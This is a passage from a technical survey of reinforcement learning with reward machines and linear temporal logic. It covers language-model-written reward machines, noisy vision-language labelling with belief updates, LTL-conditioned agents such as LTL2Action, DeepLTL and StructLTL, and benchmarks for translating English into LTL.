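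Three seeds are few for reinforcement learning, where results can vary a lot between runs. The small number of seeds hardly matters on the harder MiniGrid tasks and in Craftium, where the gap between some success and almost none is large, but it matters more for the smaller differences in Meta-World.

The choice of baselines limits the results more. Most of the other agents received a reward only at the end of the task, while the agent with a machine was also rewarded for useful steps along the way. Meta-World comes with detailed rewards that experts designed, but Castanyer and colleagues removed them for the comparison. The experiments therefore show that rewards from a language model are much better than almost no rewards, but not whether the machine is as good as an expert's reward function or better than ordinary reward code written by the same language model. Castanyer and colleagues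 discuss Eureka, a system that writes such code, but did not test it.

Two of the results also depended on the human corrections. KeyCorridor was one of the three harder MiniGrid tasks, and a person had adjusted the machines for all the Meta-World tasks. The diamond task is better evidence for automatic generation, because the language model generated that machine without human help. However, the printed version of the machine mistakenly lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond under the transition for wood, so anyone who followed it literally would reward the agent only for wood. This may be a printing error, since the trained agent went on to collect the other materials.

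### Rewards, descriptions and a new task

To find out which part of ARM-FM was responsible for the improvement, Castanyer and colleagues trained a single agent on one, three, five or ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at the same time. They compared four versions:

- With neither the machine's rewards nor the descriptions, the agent failed as the number of tasks grew.
- With only the descriptions, the agent had a weak learning signal, and its performance fell quickly as they added tasks.
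- With only the rewards, it could learn several tasks but struggled, because it didn't know which stage it was in.
- With both, it kept a high success rate even with ten tasks.

The version with only rewards has the same problem as in the coffee task. The same action in the same place may earn a reward in one stage and nothing in another, and the agent can't tell which stage it is in. This test shows that the agent needs some information about the stage, but not that it has to be in English. A comparison with an agent that received a stage number instead would have been useful.

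The embeddings have a clearer advantage when the agent faces a new task. Castanyer and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks, then gave it a reward machine for a third without further training. The third task combined familiar steps, such as picking up a blue key and standing to the right of a blue pyramid. The agent solved it by reusing what it had learned, because the descriptions of these steps had embeddings close to ones from training. The researchers describe this as a demonstration and don't report a success rate over many new tasks. The agent also still needs a new reward machine and new labelling code for each task, and there is no reason to expect it to manage a step unlike any it has practised.

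### How often the machines are correct

An agent can learn the intended task only if the reward machine describes it correctly. To measure how often it does, Castanyer and colleagues had language models of different sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write reward machines, labelling code and stage descriptions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the output was correct.

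Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Writing the automaton and writing the labelling code required somewhat different abilities. Mistral-Small, for instance, was better at producing a valid automaton than correct labelling code. A correct automaton is of little use if the code returns the wrong propositions.

These scores reflect only the judge's assessment. The judge wrote none of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B and may miss the same kinds of mistakes. The positive loop in the Meta-World machine shows that a draft can pass a review and still contain an error. A stronger test would run each machine on episodes with known outcomes and check whether it reached its final stage only when the agent had completed the task. XLand-MiniGrid would suit this test because its tasks already have formal definitions of success.

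### What the agent and the labelling code depend on

A person can read the machine to see what the agent is rewarded for, and can follow which stage the agent has reached during an episode. But the machine contains no rule for how to walk to the key or close a gripper. A neural network makes those decisions, so if the agent stands still in front of an open door, the machine shows only that the agent should be heading for the goal. ARM-FM therefore explains less of the agent's behavior than Pradyot's formulas, which a person could read to find out why the robot went to a particular basket.

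The labelling code relies on information that is easy to get in a simulator. To check whether the door in DoorKey is open, the function searches every square of the grid, regardless of what the agent can see. In the task with two locked doors, the function detects that the agent has entered the goal room by checking whether it is in the five leftmost columns. This works only if the goal room is always on that side and the agent has no other reason to enter those columns.

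Labelling functions often need access to the environment's internal state, which may not be available when an agent has only images or works in the real world (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026, *RM-VLM*). The language model can still write the automaton for a robot with a camera, but something else has to recognise from the image that the door is open.

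## Recognising the symbols of a reward machine in images

When a robot has to judge from a camera image whether a drawer is open, one mistake can send the reward machine to the wrong stage. Suppose the task is to open a drawer and then put a cube in it. If the labelling function marks the drawer as open while it is still shut, the machine gives the reward for opening it and moves on to the cube stage. The robot then tries to put the cube into a closed drawer. Using a better language model to write the reward machine wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake comes from the labelling function.

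Even a low error rate is a problem over a whole episode, because the labelling function can be wrong at every step. If it gives a false alarm on 1% of images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 images is 63%. Parac and Ardon measured the effect in a grid world where an agent must visit six objects in an order that depends on their colours. They flipped 2% of the labels at random, and an agent that treated every label as correct ended up in the wrong stage of the reward machine in 46% of episodes.

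### How much a detection is worth

A noisy labelling function gives each proposition a probability instead of a value of true or false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) calculates this probability with Bayes' rule, from the detector's error rates and how often the proposition is true. In the paper's example, an office has 108 squares, 2 of which contain a coffee machine, and a detector for coffee machines is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there.

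In 10,800 steps spread evenly across the office, the agent is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector detects 198 of these. It also gives 106 false alarms on the other 10,600 steps, so only 198 of its 304 detections (65%) are correct. The events that advance a reward machine are often rare, so a detector can be very accurate overall even when about a third of its detections, the cases that matter most, are wrong.

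### Beliefs over the stages of a machine

An agent with uncertain labels can assign a probability to each stage of the reward machine and use these probabilities, called a belief, as an input to its policy. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares several ways to calculate this belief. The agents received the true rewards during training, so the uncertainty affected only what they knew about their progress.

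In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that a square contains gold. After one dig, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. If it treats a second dig in the same square as independent evidence, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and after ten digs it reaches 0.97. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 0.3.

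The trained agents exploited this error by repeatedly digging in the same square. Another agent had to leave a house once the kitchen was clean. It often stayed in the foyer without looking into the kitchen, while its belief that all the chores were done kept rising. One agent that instead treated each label as certain often drove through a red light in reverse, because its camera faced forwards and couldn't see the light.

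Li and colleagues got the best results from a neural network that predicts the stage directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated detections may add nothing new. Agents with this network did about as well as agents with the true labels. However, the network needs training examples for each machine, and the researchers used 2,000 labelled episodes per domain. They also found that GPT-4o, without special training, labelled images of the traffic light task nearly as well as a network trained for that task.

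### Learning the symbols from labelled recordings

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, train a network to recognise only the individual propositions. The same network can then serve any reward machine that uses them. The method works as follows:

1. A neural network learns from labelled recordings which propositions are true in each state.
2. Someone writes a reward machine with these propositions.
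3. The agent practises the task. The network labels each state, the machine pays rewards based on those labels, and PPO trains the policy. The agent never receives the true reward.

One of their domains, GeoGrid, is an 8-by-8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours. The network learned from 5,000 recorded episodes of 100 random moves each, or about half a million labelled states. In the other, DrawerWorld, a robot arm handles two drawers and three boxes. The researchers steered the arm for 350 episodes and never deliberately handled more than one box in an episode.

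A robot that moves at random almost never picks up a box, so it would hardly ever receive a reward. Li and colleagues therefore also use the recordings to learn how close each state is to making each proposition true or false. They combine these values to estimate progress towards a whole condition, taking the smallest value for "and" and the largest for "or", and use this estimate for reward shaping.

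The estimate for "and" can be too high. Suppose γ is 0.97, and the agent is 3 steps from a red circle, 5 from a blue triangle and 9 from the red triangle it needs. The value is 0.97³ = 0.91 for "red" and 0.97⁵ = 0.86 for "triangle", so the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.86. The correct value is 0.97⁹ = 0.76. An appendix to the first version of the paper reports that the researchers left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because this worked much better. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't apply.

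The method was compared with three end-to-end approaches, which learn whole tasks from the same recordings. The first trained a network to imitate the recordings, given a description of the task in temporal logic. The second trained a network to imitate the episodes that had earned some reward on each task. The third trained a reward model to predict each task's reward from the history, then used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The last two had the advantage that the test tasks were available in advance.

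None of the three reliably solved any task, and all scored zero throughout DrawerWorld. The reward model gave high scores there to behaviour that earned almost no true reward, so the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. With Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the agent always picked up all three boxes in the right order, although no recording showed this. In 61% of attempts, it found and lifted a green box that might be in a closed drawer. These DrawerWorld results depended on the shaping rewards, without which the agent also scored zero.

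The recordings contained few or no examples of the complete tasks, which favoured an approach that combines simple parts. The comparison doesn't show how well end-to-end learning would do with many more examples. It also provides little evidence about performance with camera images, because the agent in DrawerWorld received a list of 78 numbers with the positions of the objects and the gripper, and the GeoGrid "images" encode the colour and shape in each square directly. A program with access to the simulator provided the labels, whereas people might have to provide them for a real robot.

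### Labels from a vision-language model

RM-VLM, which Parac and Ardon presented in November 2026, gets its labels from a vision-language model, a model that can answer questions about images. They used Gemma-4-31B both to label images and to write the reward machines. For each proposition, such as "the drawer is open", the model receives a description of the scene, one example image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. It then labels the images in a set of recordings. Running the model at every step of online training or evaluation would take too much computation, so a small network learns to copy its labels.

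The agent learns offline, from the recordings alone, and takes the belief over stages as an additional input. Its reward is the change in the total reward the machine is expected to have given so far. If finishing a task gives a reward of 1 and the belief that it is finished rises from 0 to 0.06, the agent receives 0.06. If the belief later falls, the agent loses the difference. An isolated false detection therefore gives the agent much less reward than it would if the agent treated every label as correct.

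### Expert-written machines in the policy experiments

Parac and Ardon trained the RM-VLM policies using propositions, reward machines and prior probabilities written by experts, so none of the success rates for RM-VLM come from a reward machine that a language model wrote. They tested generation from text separately, with ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, and did not report an experiment that went from an English sentence to a trained policy.

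In the separate test, all 120 of the language model's machines were equivalent to the expert's version when the model was given the expert's propositions. When it had to invent the propositions too, 114 of 120 were equivalent. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. Two machines counted as equivalent if the same minimal sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long, completed the task. This is a stricter test than having another language model judge the machines, as Castanyer and colleagues did for ARM-FM.

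These results depended on how the researchers prompted the model. They told it to write a small machine for each independent part of a task, and a program then combined these machines. When they asked for a single machine instead, only 87 of 120 were equivalent, and the model failed every time on three robot tasks whose parts can be done in any order. The prompts also listed physical facts about each environment, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened. Anyone using the system in a new environment would have to write down such facts about it.

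### One belief update

Suppose an agent in GeoGrid has to reach a red object, and its machine has two stages, "searching" and "finished". After each image, the new belief in a stage u′ is proportional to

Σ b(u) · P(L | u) · P(report | L)

Here b(u) is the previous belief that the machine is in stage u, L is a possible set of true propositions, and P(L | u) is the prior probability of that set in stage u. P(report | L) is the probability that the vision-language model would give the answers it gave if L were the true set. The sum covers every combination of u and L that takes the machine to u′.

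In Parac and Ardon's example, the model detects a true proposition 90% of the time (the true-positive rate) and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time (the false-positive rate). Of the 64 squares, 58 are empty and 6 contain an object. The agent is certain that it is still searching, and the model reports "red" but no other colour and no shape. There are three kinds of explanation:

- **The square is empty.** The model gave one false alarm and was right about the other four propositions. The probability is 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.0369.
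- **The square contains a red object.** The model recognised the colour but missed the shape. The probability is 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.0024.
- **The square contains a green or blue object.** The model missed both its colour and its shape and also gave a false alarm. The probability is only 0.00003.

The belief that the agent has finished is therefore 0.0024 / (0.0369 + 0.0024 + 0.00003), or about 0.06. An agent that trusted the label would have treated the task as finished and stopped there.

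The agent's belief is this low mostly because the shape is missing. Every object in GeoGrid has a shape, so a colour without one suggests that the label may be wrong. If the agent considered only the "red" label, its belief would be 0.37. If the model outputs both "red" and "circle", the belief rises to 0.84.

The reward machines for the robot tasks have a similar check. They include extra stages for preconditions, such as unlocking the drawer, so a false detection of "drawer open" can't move the machine to the end of the task while the drawer is still locked.

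### Success rates in three domains

Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM in a version of GeoGrid and two harder domains. In OGBench-Scene, a robot arm operates a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent collects boxes and balls in a 3D room seen in first person. Its propositions describe events, such as having just picked up something red, so the vision-language model has to find the frame in which each object disappears.

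The baselines were behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings, and two methods that ask the same vision-language model about the whole task. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shows the model the frames in random order and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. Success detection asks for the first frame in which the whole task is complete. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

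| Task | Behaviour cloning | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | |
| Sequence: three triangles in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Loop: the same sequence repeatedly* | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Logic: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Safety: three colours in order, no triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| **OGBench-Scene** | | | | |
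| Open: drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Cube-in-Drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Cube+Window: cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup** | | | | |
| Sequence: three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Logic: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
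| Safety: three balls in order, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Alternation: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

*Completed rounds as a share of those completed by an agent with true labels.

RM-VLM did best on every task, usually by a wide margin. One reason is that the reward machine records what the agent has already done. On the task of reaching a triangle and then a circle, GVL's progress estimates had a correlation of only 0.54 with the true order of the frames. Colouring visited objects yellow, so that each image showed what the agent had already done, raised the correlation to 0.88. When the researchers used the labels to split each episode at the triangle and estimated progress separately in each part, it reached 0.99. Splitting made almost no difference on "reach a red object or a triangle", a task with no set order.

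Memory doesn't explain all of the gap. A single image can show whether the cube is in the drawer, yet success detection led to a success rate of 0.02 on that task. The example images may have contributed to the gap, since the model had them when it labelled propositions but not when it judged whole tasks.

The recordings also made some of the tasks easier to learn, because the agents didn't have to discover the right behaviour by themselves, although imitation alone was not enough. The recordings came from a scripted policy that knew the tasks and, at each step, headed for the next useful object with a probability of 70% in GeoGrid and 90% in MiniWorld-Pickup.

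In another GeoGrid experiment, agents learned online by practising in the environment. Agents trained with the vision-language model's labels eventually did as well as agents trained by Ground-Compose-Reinforce with true labels. The model's labels were 99.6% accurate in this experiment, and the small network trained to copy them was close to 100% accurate, presumably because training averaged out the model's occasional random mistakes.

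### The window that the model could not judge

To find out how much the belief helps, Parac and Ardon compared it with two simpler methods. One trusts every label. The other keeps a belief but doesn't use knowledge about which propositions occur together or what has to happen first. They also trained an agent with true labels. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, all of these agents did about equally well because the labels were reliable. The low score on the MiniWorld safety task, for instance, has little to do with labelling, since the agent with true labels reached only 0.58. The differences appeared in OGBench-Scene:

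| Task | Trust every label | Simple belief | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube-in-Drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube+Window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Keeping probabilities was no better than trusting every label. The improvement came from the additional knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it mattered most, because the two simpler methods also used machines without the extra stages for preconditions. The methods are easier to compare in a GeoGrid test with artificial errors, where they all used the same machine. With 2% of labels flipped, the agent with the full belief solved the Logic task 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the agent that trusted every label. The agent with the simple belief failed completely.

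Close+Lock is the only task where the full belief fell far short of true labels. It is also the only one that requires the agent to recognise that the drawer and window are closed, and the vision-language model was bad at this. Its answers about whether the window was fully open were right 59% of the time. The window was not fully open in 64% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. The published figures imply that the model answered "yes" for about 40% of the images with a fully open window and 30% of the others. A "yes" therefore provides very little information, raising the agent's belief that the window is fully open from 0.50 to only 0.57.

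The small network had fixed the labels in GeoGrid but didn't fix these, probably because the mistakes were systematic. Repeated mistakes are also a problem for the belief, which is calculated as if the errors in successive images were independent. The robot that kept digging in the same square had a similar problem.

The result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the labels. When Parac and Ardon trained on the same predicted labels with a different offline algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, success on Close+Lock rose from 0.53 to 0.92, but success on the two tasks with the cube fell to 0.61 and 0.47. The gap between 0.53 and 0.97 therefore shows how much the bad labels lowered success for one particular learner.

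### Labelled data, ambiguous images and counting

RM-VLM still needs some labelled data. To update its belief, the agent needs the true-positive and false-positive rates for every proposition, which Parac and Ardon estimate by comparing predicted labels with true ones on a small set of recordings. The method tolerates some error in these estimates. In the Logic task with 2% of labels flipped, assuming half or twice the real error rate hardly changed the results. With 5% flipped, assuming twice the real rate reduced success from 0.52 to zero, because the belief became too vague for the agent to learn from.

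Parac and Ardon also warn that the method works best when a proposition has a clear visual appearance. The model that struggled with the window recognised whether the cube was in the drawer with 99% accuracy. It recognised whether the drawer was unlocked, which is shown by the colour of its handle, with 98% accuracy. Someone who writes an instruction for such a robot would do well to check which propositions the model can recognise, and rephrase the others if possible. The remaining limit they mention is that reward machines cannot handle unlimited counting, which better labels would not change.

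## Agents that take temporal logic formulas as instructions

A reward machine usually describes one task. If someone has trained a robot to put a cube in a drawer and now wants it to open the window first, they have to write a new machine and usually train the robot again. Several research groups have instead trained a single agent that takes the instruction as input and can follow new ones without further training. They write the instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

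### Eventually, always and until

LTL combines propositions using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time. A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of steps, and each step has its own set of true propositions. If φ and ψ are any two formulas, the time operators are:

- **Next**, ○φ: φ holds at the next step.
- **Until**, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
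- **Eventually**, ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later step. This is short for "true U φ".
- **Always**, □φ: φ holds now and at every later step. This is short for ¬◇¬φ.

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use the example of an agent on a grid with coloured squares. The propositions R, G and B are true when the agent stands on a red, green or blue square. "Reach red, then green, and never touch blue" becomes

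◇(R ∧ ◇G) ∧ □¬B

Suppose the agent stands on a plain square, then a red one, another plain one and finally a green one, where it stays. At the second step R is true, and ◇G is true because green comes later, so the first half of the formula holds. The agent never touches blue, so the second half holds too, and the sequence satisfies the formula. If the third square is blue instead, the first half still holds but □¬B is false, so the whole formula is false.

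The formula □¬B is less ambiguous than the English instruction "never touch blue". A person who says this may only mean that the agent should avoid blue on the way to green, but the formula forbids touching blue at any time.

### Training for one formula or for any formula

If the formula stays the same throughout training, the agent can treat it much like a reward machine. A program converts the formula into an automaton, and the agent learns what to do in each automaton state. This doesn't work for an agent that has to follow new formulas, because their automata have states the agent has never encountered. Such an agent needs a description of the task that lets it reuse what it learned from other formulas, and the methods below differ mainly in the description they use.

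### Rewriting the formula after every step

In LTL2Action, the agent receives the part of the instruction that it still has to carry out. After each step, a program rewrites the formula by these rules, where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten versions of φ and ψ:

- A proposition becomes true or false, according to the labelling function.
- ◇φ becomes φ′ ∨ ◇φ.
- □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

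Here is what happens to the example when the agent reaches red and then green:

1. **The agent steps on red.** R becomes true and ◇G remains ◇G, so the first half becomes ◇G ∨ ◇(R ∧ ◇G). The second option also requires green, so this simplifies to ◇G. The ban on blue stays as it was. What remains is ◇G ∧ □¬B.
2. **The agent steps on green.** ◇G becomes true. What remains is □¬B.

The agent has now visited both squares, but the formula is not yet true because the agent could still touch blue later. This causes a problem for the reward, which is 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false, and 0 otherwise. With this formula the agent could never earn the 1. In their experiments, Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore wrote bans with "until":

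¬B U (R ∧ (¬B U G))

The formula ¬B U (R ∧ (¬B U G)) means "avoid blue until you reach red, then avoid blue until you reach green". When the agent reaches red, the formula becomes ¬B U G. When the agent then reaches green, the formula becomes true and the agent receives its reward. If the agent touches blue before then, the formula becomes false.

The policy is a neural network that receives the observation and what remains of the formula after rewriting. It needs no memory of earlier steps, since this remaining formula contains everything about the past that matters for the task. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the best policy of this kind achieves as much reward as the best policy that remembers the whole episode.

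They tested the agent in LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid with 12 letters that each appear twice. Each episode used a random formula from a set of more than 970 million, so most of the formulas were new to the agent. Each formula specified one or two sequences of letters to visit and other letters to avoid on the way. The agent's average total reward was 0.98 out of a possible 1. An agent that received the original formula without rewriting, and had to remember its own progress, reached only 0.32.

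The agent again earned a reward of 0.98 on sequences twice as long as any in training. Its reward dropped to 0.57 when it had to complete three sequences in parallel.

### Short-sighted agents

A simpler method is to work out which propositions would bring the agent closer to finishing, and train it to reach one of them at a time. Vaezipoor and colleagues call this approach myopic, and show how it can fail. In one of their examples, one room has a blue square and a red square, another has a blue square and a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A myopic agent is only told to go to blue first, so it ends up in the wrong room half the time. LTL2Action's agent receives the whole formula and can learn to choose the right room.

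In LetterWorld, the myopic agent reached a reward of 0.88 on ordinary tasks and 0.71 on the longer sequences, but on tasks with three parallel sequences it only matched LTL2Action, at 0.58. Planning ahead is useful only if the agent can interpret the whole formula, and LTL2Action's network has to learn from examples what each operator means.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) avoids this by converting the formula into a Büchi automaton, which tracks progress as a reward machine does but marks some states as "accepting" instead of giving rewards. A sequence satisfies the formula if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. This also covers tasks that never end, such as □◇blue ∧ □◇green, which means visiting blue and green again and again. LTL2Action can't learn such tasks because the formula never becomes true or false.

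DeepLTL works as follows:

1. During training, the agent practises random sequences of subgoals, such as "reach red while avoiding blue, then reach green". It receives 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid.
2. When someone gives the trained agent a formula, a program builds the automaton and lists the paths that lead to an accepting state and keep returning to one. Each path becomes a sequence of subgoals.
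3. A neural network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each sequence, given its current position. The agent follows the best one.
4. When the automaton changes state, the agent chooses again.

Suppose an agent is instructed to reach green or yellow without touching blue. Green is close but mostly surrounded by blue, so the agent would succeed 60% of the time and touch blue the other 40%. Yellow is further away, but the agent would succeed 95% of the time. Ignoring the discount for delay, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for green and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for yellow, so the agent goes to yellow.

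Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, a myopic method from 2023 that searches the automaton for a route. The table shows the range of success rates across tasks that can be completed in finite time.

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 tasks) | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv, a robot among coloured zones (6 tasks) | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
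| FlatWorld, where several propositions can be true at once (5 tasks) | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL also found shorter routes. On one LetterWorld task, both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded every time, but DeepLTL took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6.

### Subgoals written as short formulas

DeepLTL describes a subgoal by listing every combination of propositions that satisfies it. With four propositions, a, b, c and d, the subgoal "a and not c" becomes four combinations: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with b and d. Each additional proposition that is irrelevant to the subgoal doubles the length of the list. The network also treats the combinations as unrelated, so what it learns about reaching a and reaching b separately doesn't help it reach both together.

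Two papers with the same title replace these lists with short formulas such as a ∧ ¬c. In a workshop paper, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) encoded the formulas with a graph neural network. They tested the agent on a chessboard where it moves like a king. Each proposition stands for a black piece and is true when the agent is on a square that piece occupies or attacks, so several are often true at once. The agent did better than DeepLTL on six of seven groups of finite tasks, with the largest gain from 69% to 83%.

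On two harder groups of endless tasks, the averages rose from 40% to 86% and from 36% to 77%, but they come from only five training runs, whose results vary widely. DeepLTL's 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points, as it would if two runs always succeeded and three always failed.

In a larger paper of the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) kept the short formulas but replaced the graph network, which learned quickly at first in their tests and then became unstable. Their new system, StructLTL, also has an attention mechanism, which lets later subgoals influence how the agent pursues the current one.

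The planning test used a modified ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. An agent that has to visit both colours must therefore go to green first, although the formula doesn't indicate this order. The test compared StructLTL with DeepLTL and with GenZ-LTL, a myopic method from 2025.

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green | 51% | 90% | 95% |
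| Visit purple or red, then green | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| Visit purple; also visit red, then yellow, then green without touching red again on the way | 13% | 47% | 81% |

GenZ-LTL's results on the first two tasks are close to those expected from an agent that picks one of two options without considering the consequences. On five other tasks in the same environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded at least 92% of the time and needed 3% to 20% fewer steps than StructLTL. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute its speed to a hand-designed filter that removes irrelevant observations.

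That filter doesn't work in a second environment, a warehouse with crates and vases, where StructLTL did best on most tasks. One instruction was to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time, DeepLTL 67%, and GenZ-LTL without its filter 6%.

The simulator gave all of these agents correct labels. A robot with a camera would have the labelling problems that Parac and Ardon studied, and none of these experiments measured how much those problems would affect the agents.

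### Translating English into LTL

Few people can write ¬B U (R ∧ (¬B U G)), so most users would need a translator. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) introduced Lang2LTL, a translator for navigation commands. It can handle commands such as going to a shop twice, but only after the bank, while avoiding a particular street. Given a map with place names, it works in a new environment without retraining. Its designers tested it on maps of 21 cities and on a physical robot that followed 52 commands in two indoor environments.

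*GinSign* (2025) divides translation into three steps:

1. **Lifting** replaces the phrases that refer to propositions with placeholders. An instruction to eventually pick up the package from room A becomes "Eventually prop1."
2. **Translation** turns the result into a formula, here ◇prop1.
3. **Grounding** replaces each placeholder with a proposition from the agent's vocabulary, such as pickUp(package, roomA). The labelling function still has to recognise when that proposition is true.

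Many published accuracy figures cover only the second step. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested the steps separately and together in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. One system they tested, nl2spec, prompts a language model and assumes that someone has already listed which phrase stands for which proposition. It also lets users correct its translations, but English and colleagues tested it without that feature. The table combines their results with those of two 2026 studies, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues' *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* and *NeuroNL2LTL*.

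| Study | System | Propositions given | Propositions to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | nl2spec with GPT-4.1-mini | 88–92% | 30–35% |
| English and colleagues | NL2TL with a specially trained model | 100% | 46–60% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% | 48% |
| Bayat and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% | Not tested |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | NeuroNL2LTL | Not tested | 28% |

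Accuracy is much lower when the system has to find the propositions itself. In the warehouse test by English and colleagues, for example, it had to recognise that "long chair" means the object called bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means wine_glass. People rarely talk like this, so the test may be harder than real use.

However, even these low scores may be too high. GPT-4.1-mini matched all the propositions in a warehouse sentence correctly at most 13% of the time, yet the complete systems scored 26% to 46% on those sentences. Those scores are identical to the ones from a more lenient test, which a wrong formula can pass by luck because it only has to correctly classify one satisfying and one violating sequence.

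The 100% for NL2TL comes from sentences based on only 43 patterns. Bayat and colleagues wanted more variety, so they generated 1,475 formulas and had language models phrase them in English. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, for example when they had more nested operators. Sentence length mattered much less. Some test sentences were also faulty. The researchers reviewed the ones every model got wrong, and their corrections raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

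Other test sets have similar faults. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that one requirement in nl2spec's hardest set includes the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", which no translator could be expected to understand.

### A reversed "if"

A wrong translation is usually still a valid formula. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* tests, 94% of the system's outputs were well-formed but only 28% had the right meaning, so a syntax checker would miss most of the errors.

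One typical mistake is to reverse an "if". In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several language models often did this with the same requirement. Consider the instruction "Only be in the lab if the door is open". The correct formula is

□(inLab → doorOpen)

The reversed version, □(doorOpen → inLab), requires the robot to be in the lab whenever the door is open. This formula is false if the door is open while the robot is in the corridor, even though the robot has done nothing wrong, so an agent trained on it would be punished for staying outside.

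In other cases it is unclear which formula is correct. Bayat and colleagues gave the models an example sentence stating that if prop_1 holds, prop_2 must always hold from that point on. They translate it as prop_1 → □prop_2, which applies only if prop_1 is true at the first step. Someone who gave this instruction to a robot would probably mean □(prop_1 → □prop_2), which applies whenever prop_1 becomes true.

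To catch mistakes, Bayat and colleagues have a program translate the formula back into English using fixed rules, and the user has to approve the result before the robot moves. Because the rules are fixed, the English reflects any error the language model made in the formula, but the user still has to notice it. The rest of the system computes a controller from a model of the robot instead of using reinforcement learning. It found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated instructions that it supports, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

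### What LTL cannot express

A formula is either true or false of a sequence, so LTL can't express that one success is better than another. The formula ◇red is true whether the agent reaches red after three steps or three million. Jackermeier and Abate add a discount for every step to make their agent finish sooner, and accept that it may sometimes choose a faster route with a slightly lower chance of success. Partial success doesn't count either. If the task is to visit ten rooms, an agent that visits nine fails just like one that visits none, whereas a reward machine could give a reward for each room.

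LTL also cannot refer to numbers. It can express "Stay at least 20 centimetres from the wall" only if a programmer has defined a proposition for that distance. A related language, signal temporal logic, can refer to measurements directly.

A formula describes a single sequence, so it can't refer to what might have happened instead. This means it can't express "never go anywhere you couldn't get back from", which is about the routes available to the agent, not the one it takes. It also can't express limits on risk, such as "keep the chance of a collision below 1%".

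Finally, LTL has no variables, so the sorting robot's rule about matching colours would need a separate clause for each colour. An agent can learn to handle unfamiliar propositions to some extent. In a small experiment by Vaezipoor and colleagues, each letter had the same numerical code in the grid and in the formula, and the agent earned an average of 0.61 on tasks with 12 letters it had not seen in training.

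## Instructions translated into predicates that the agent learns itself

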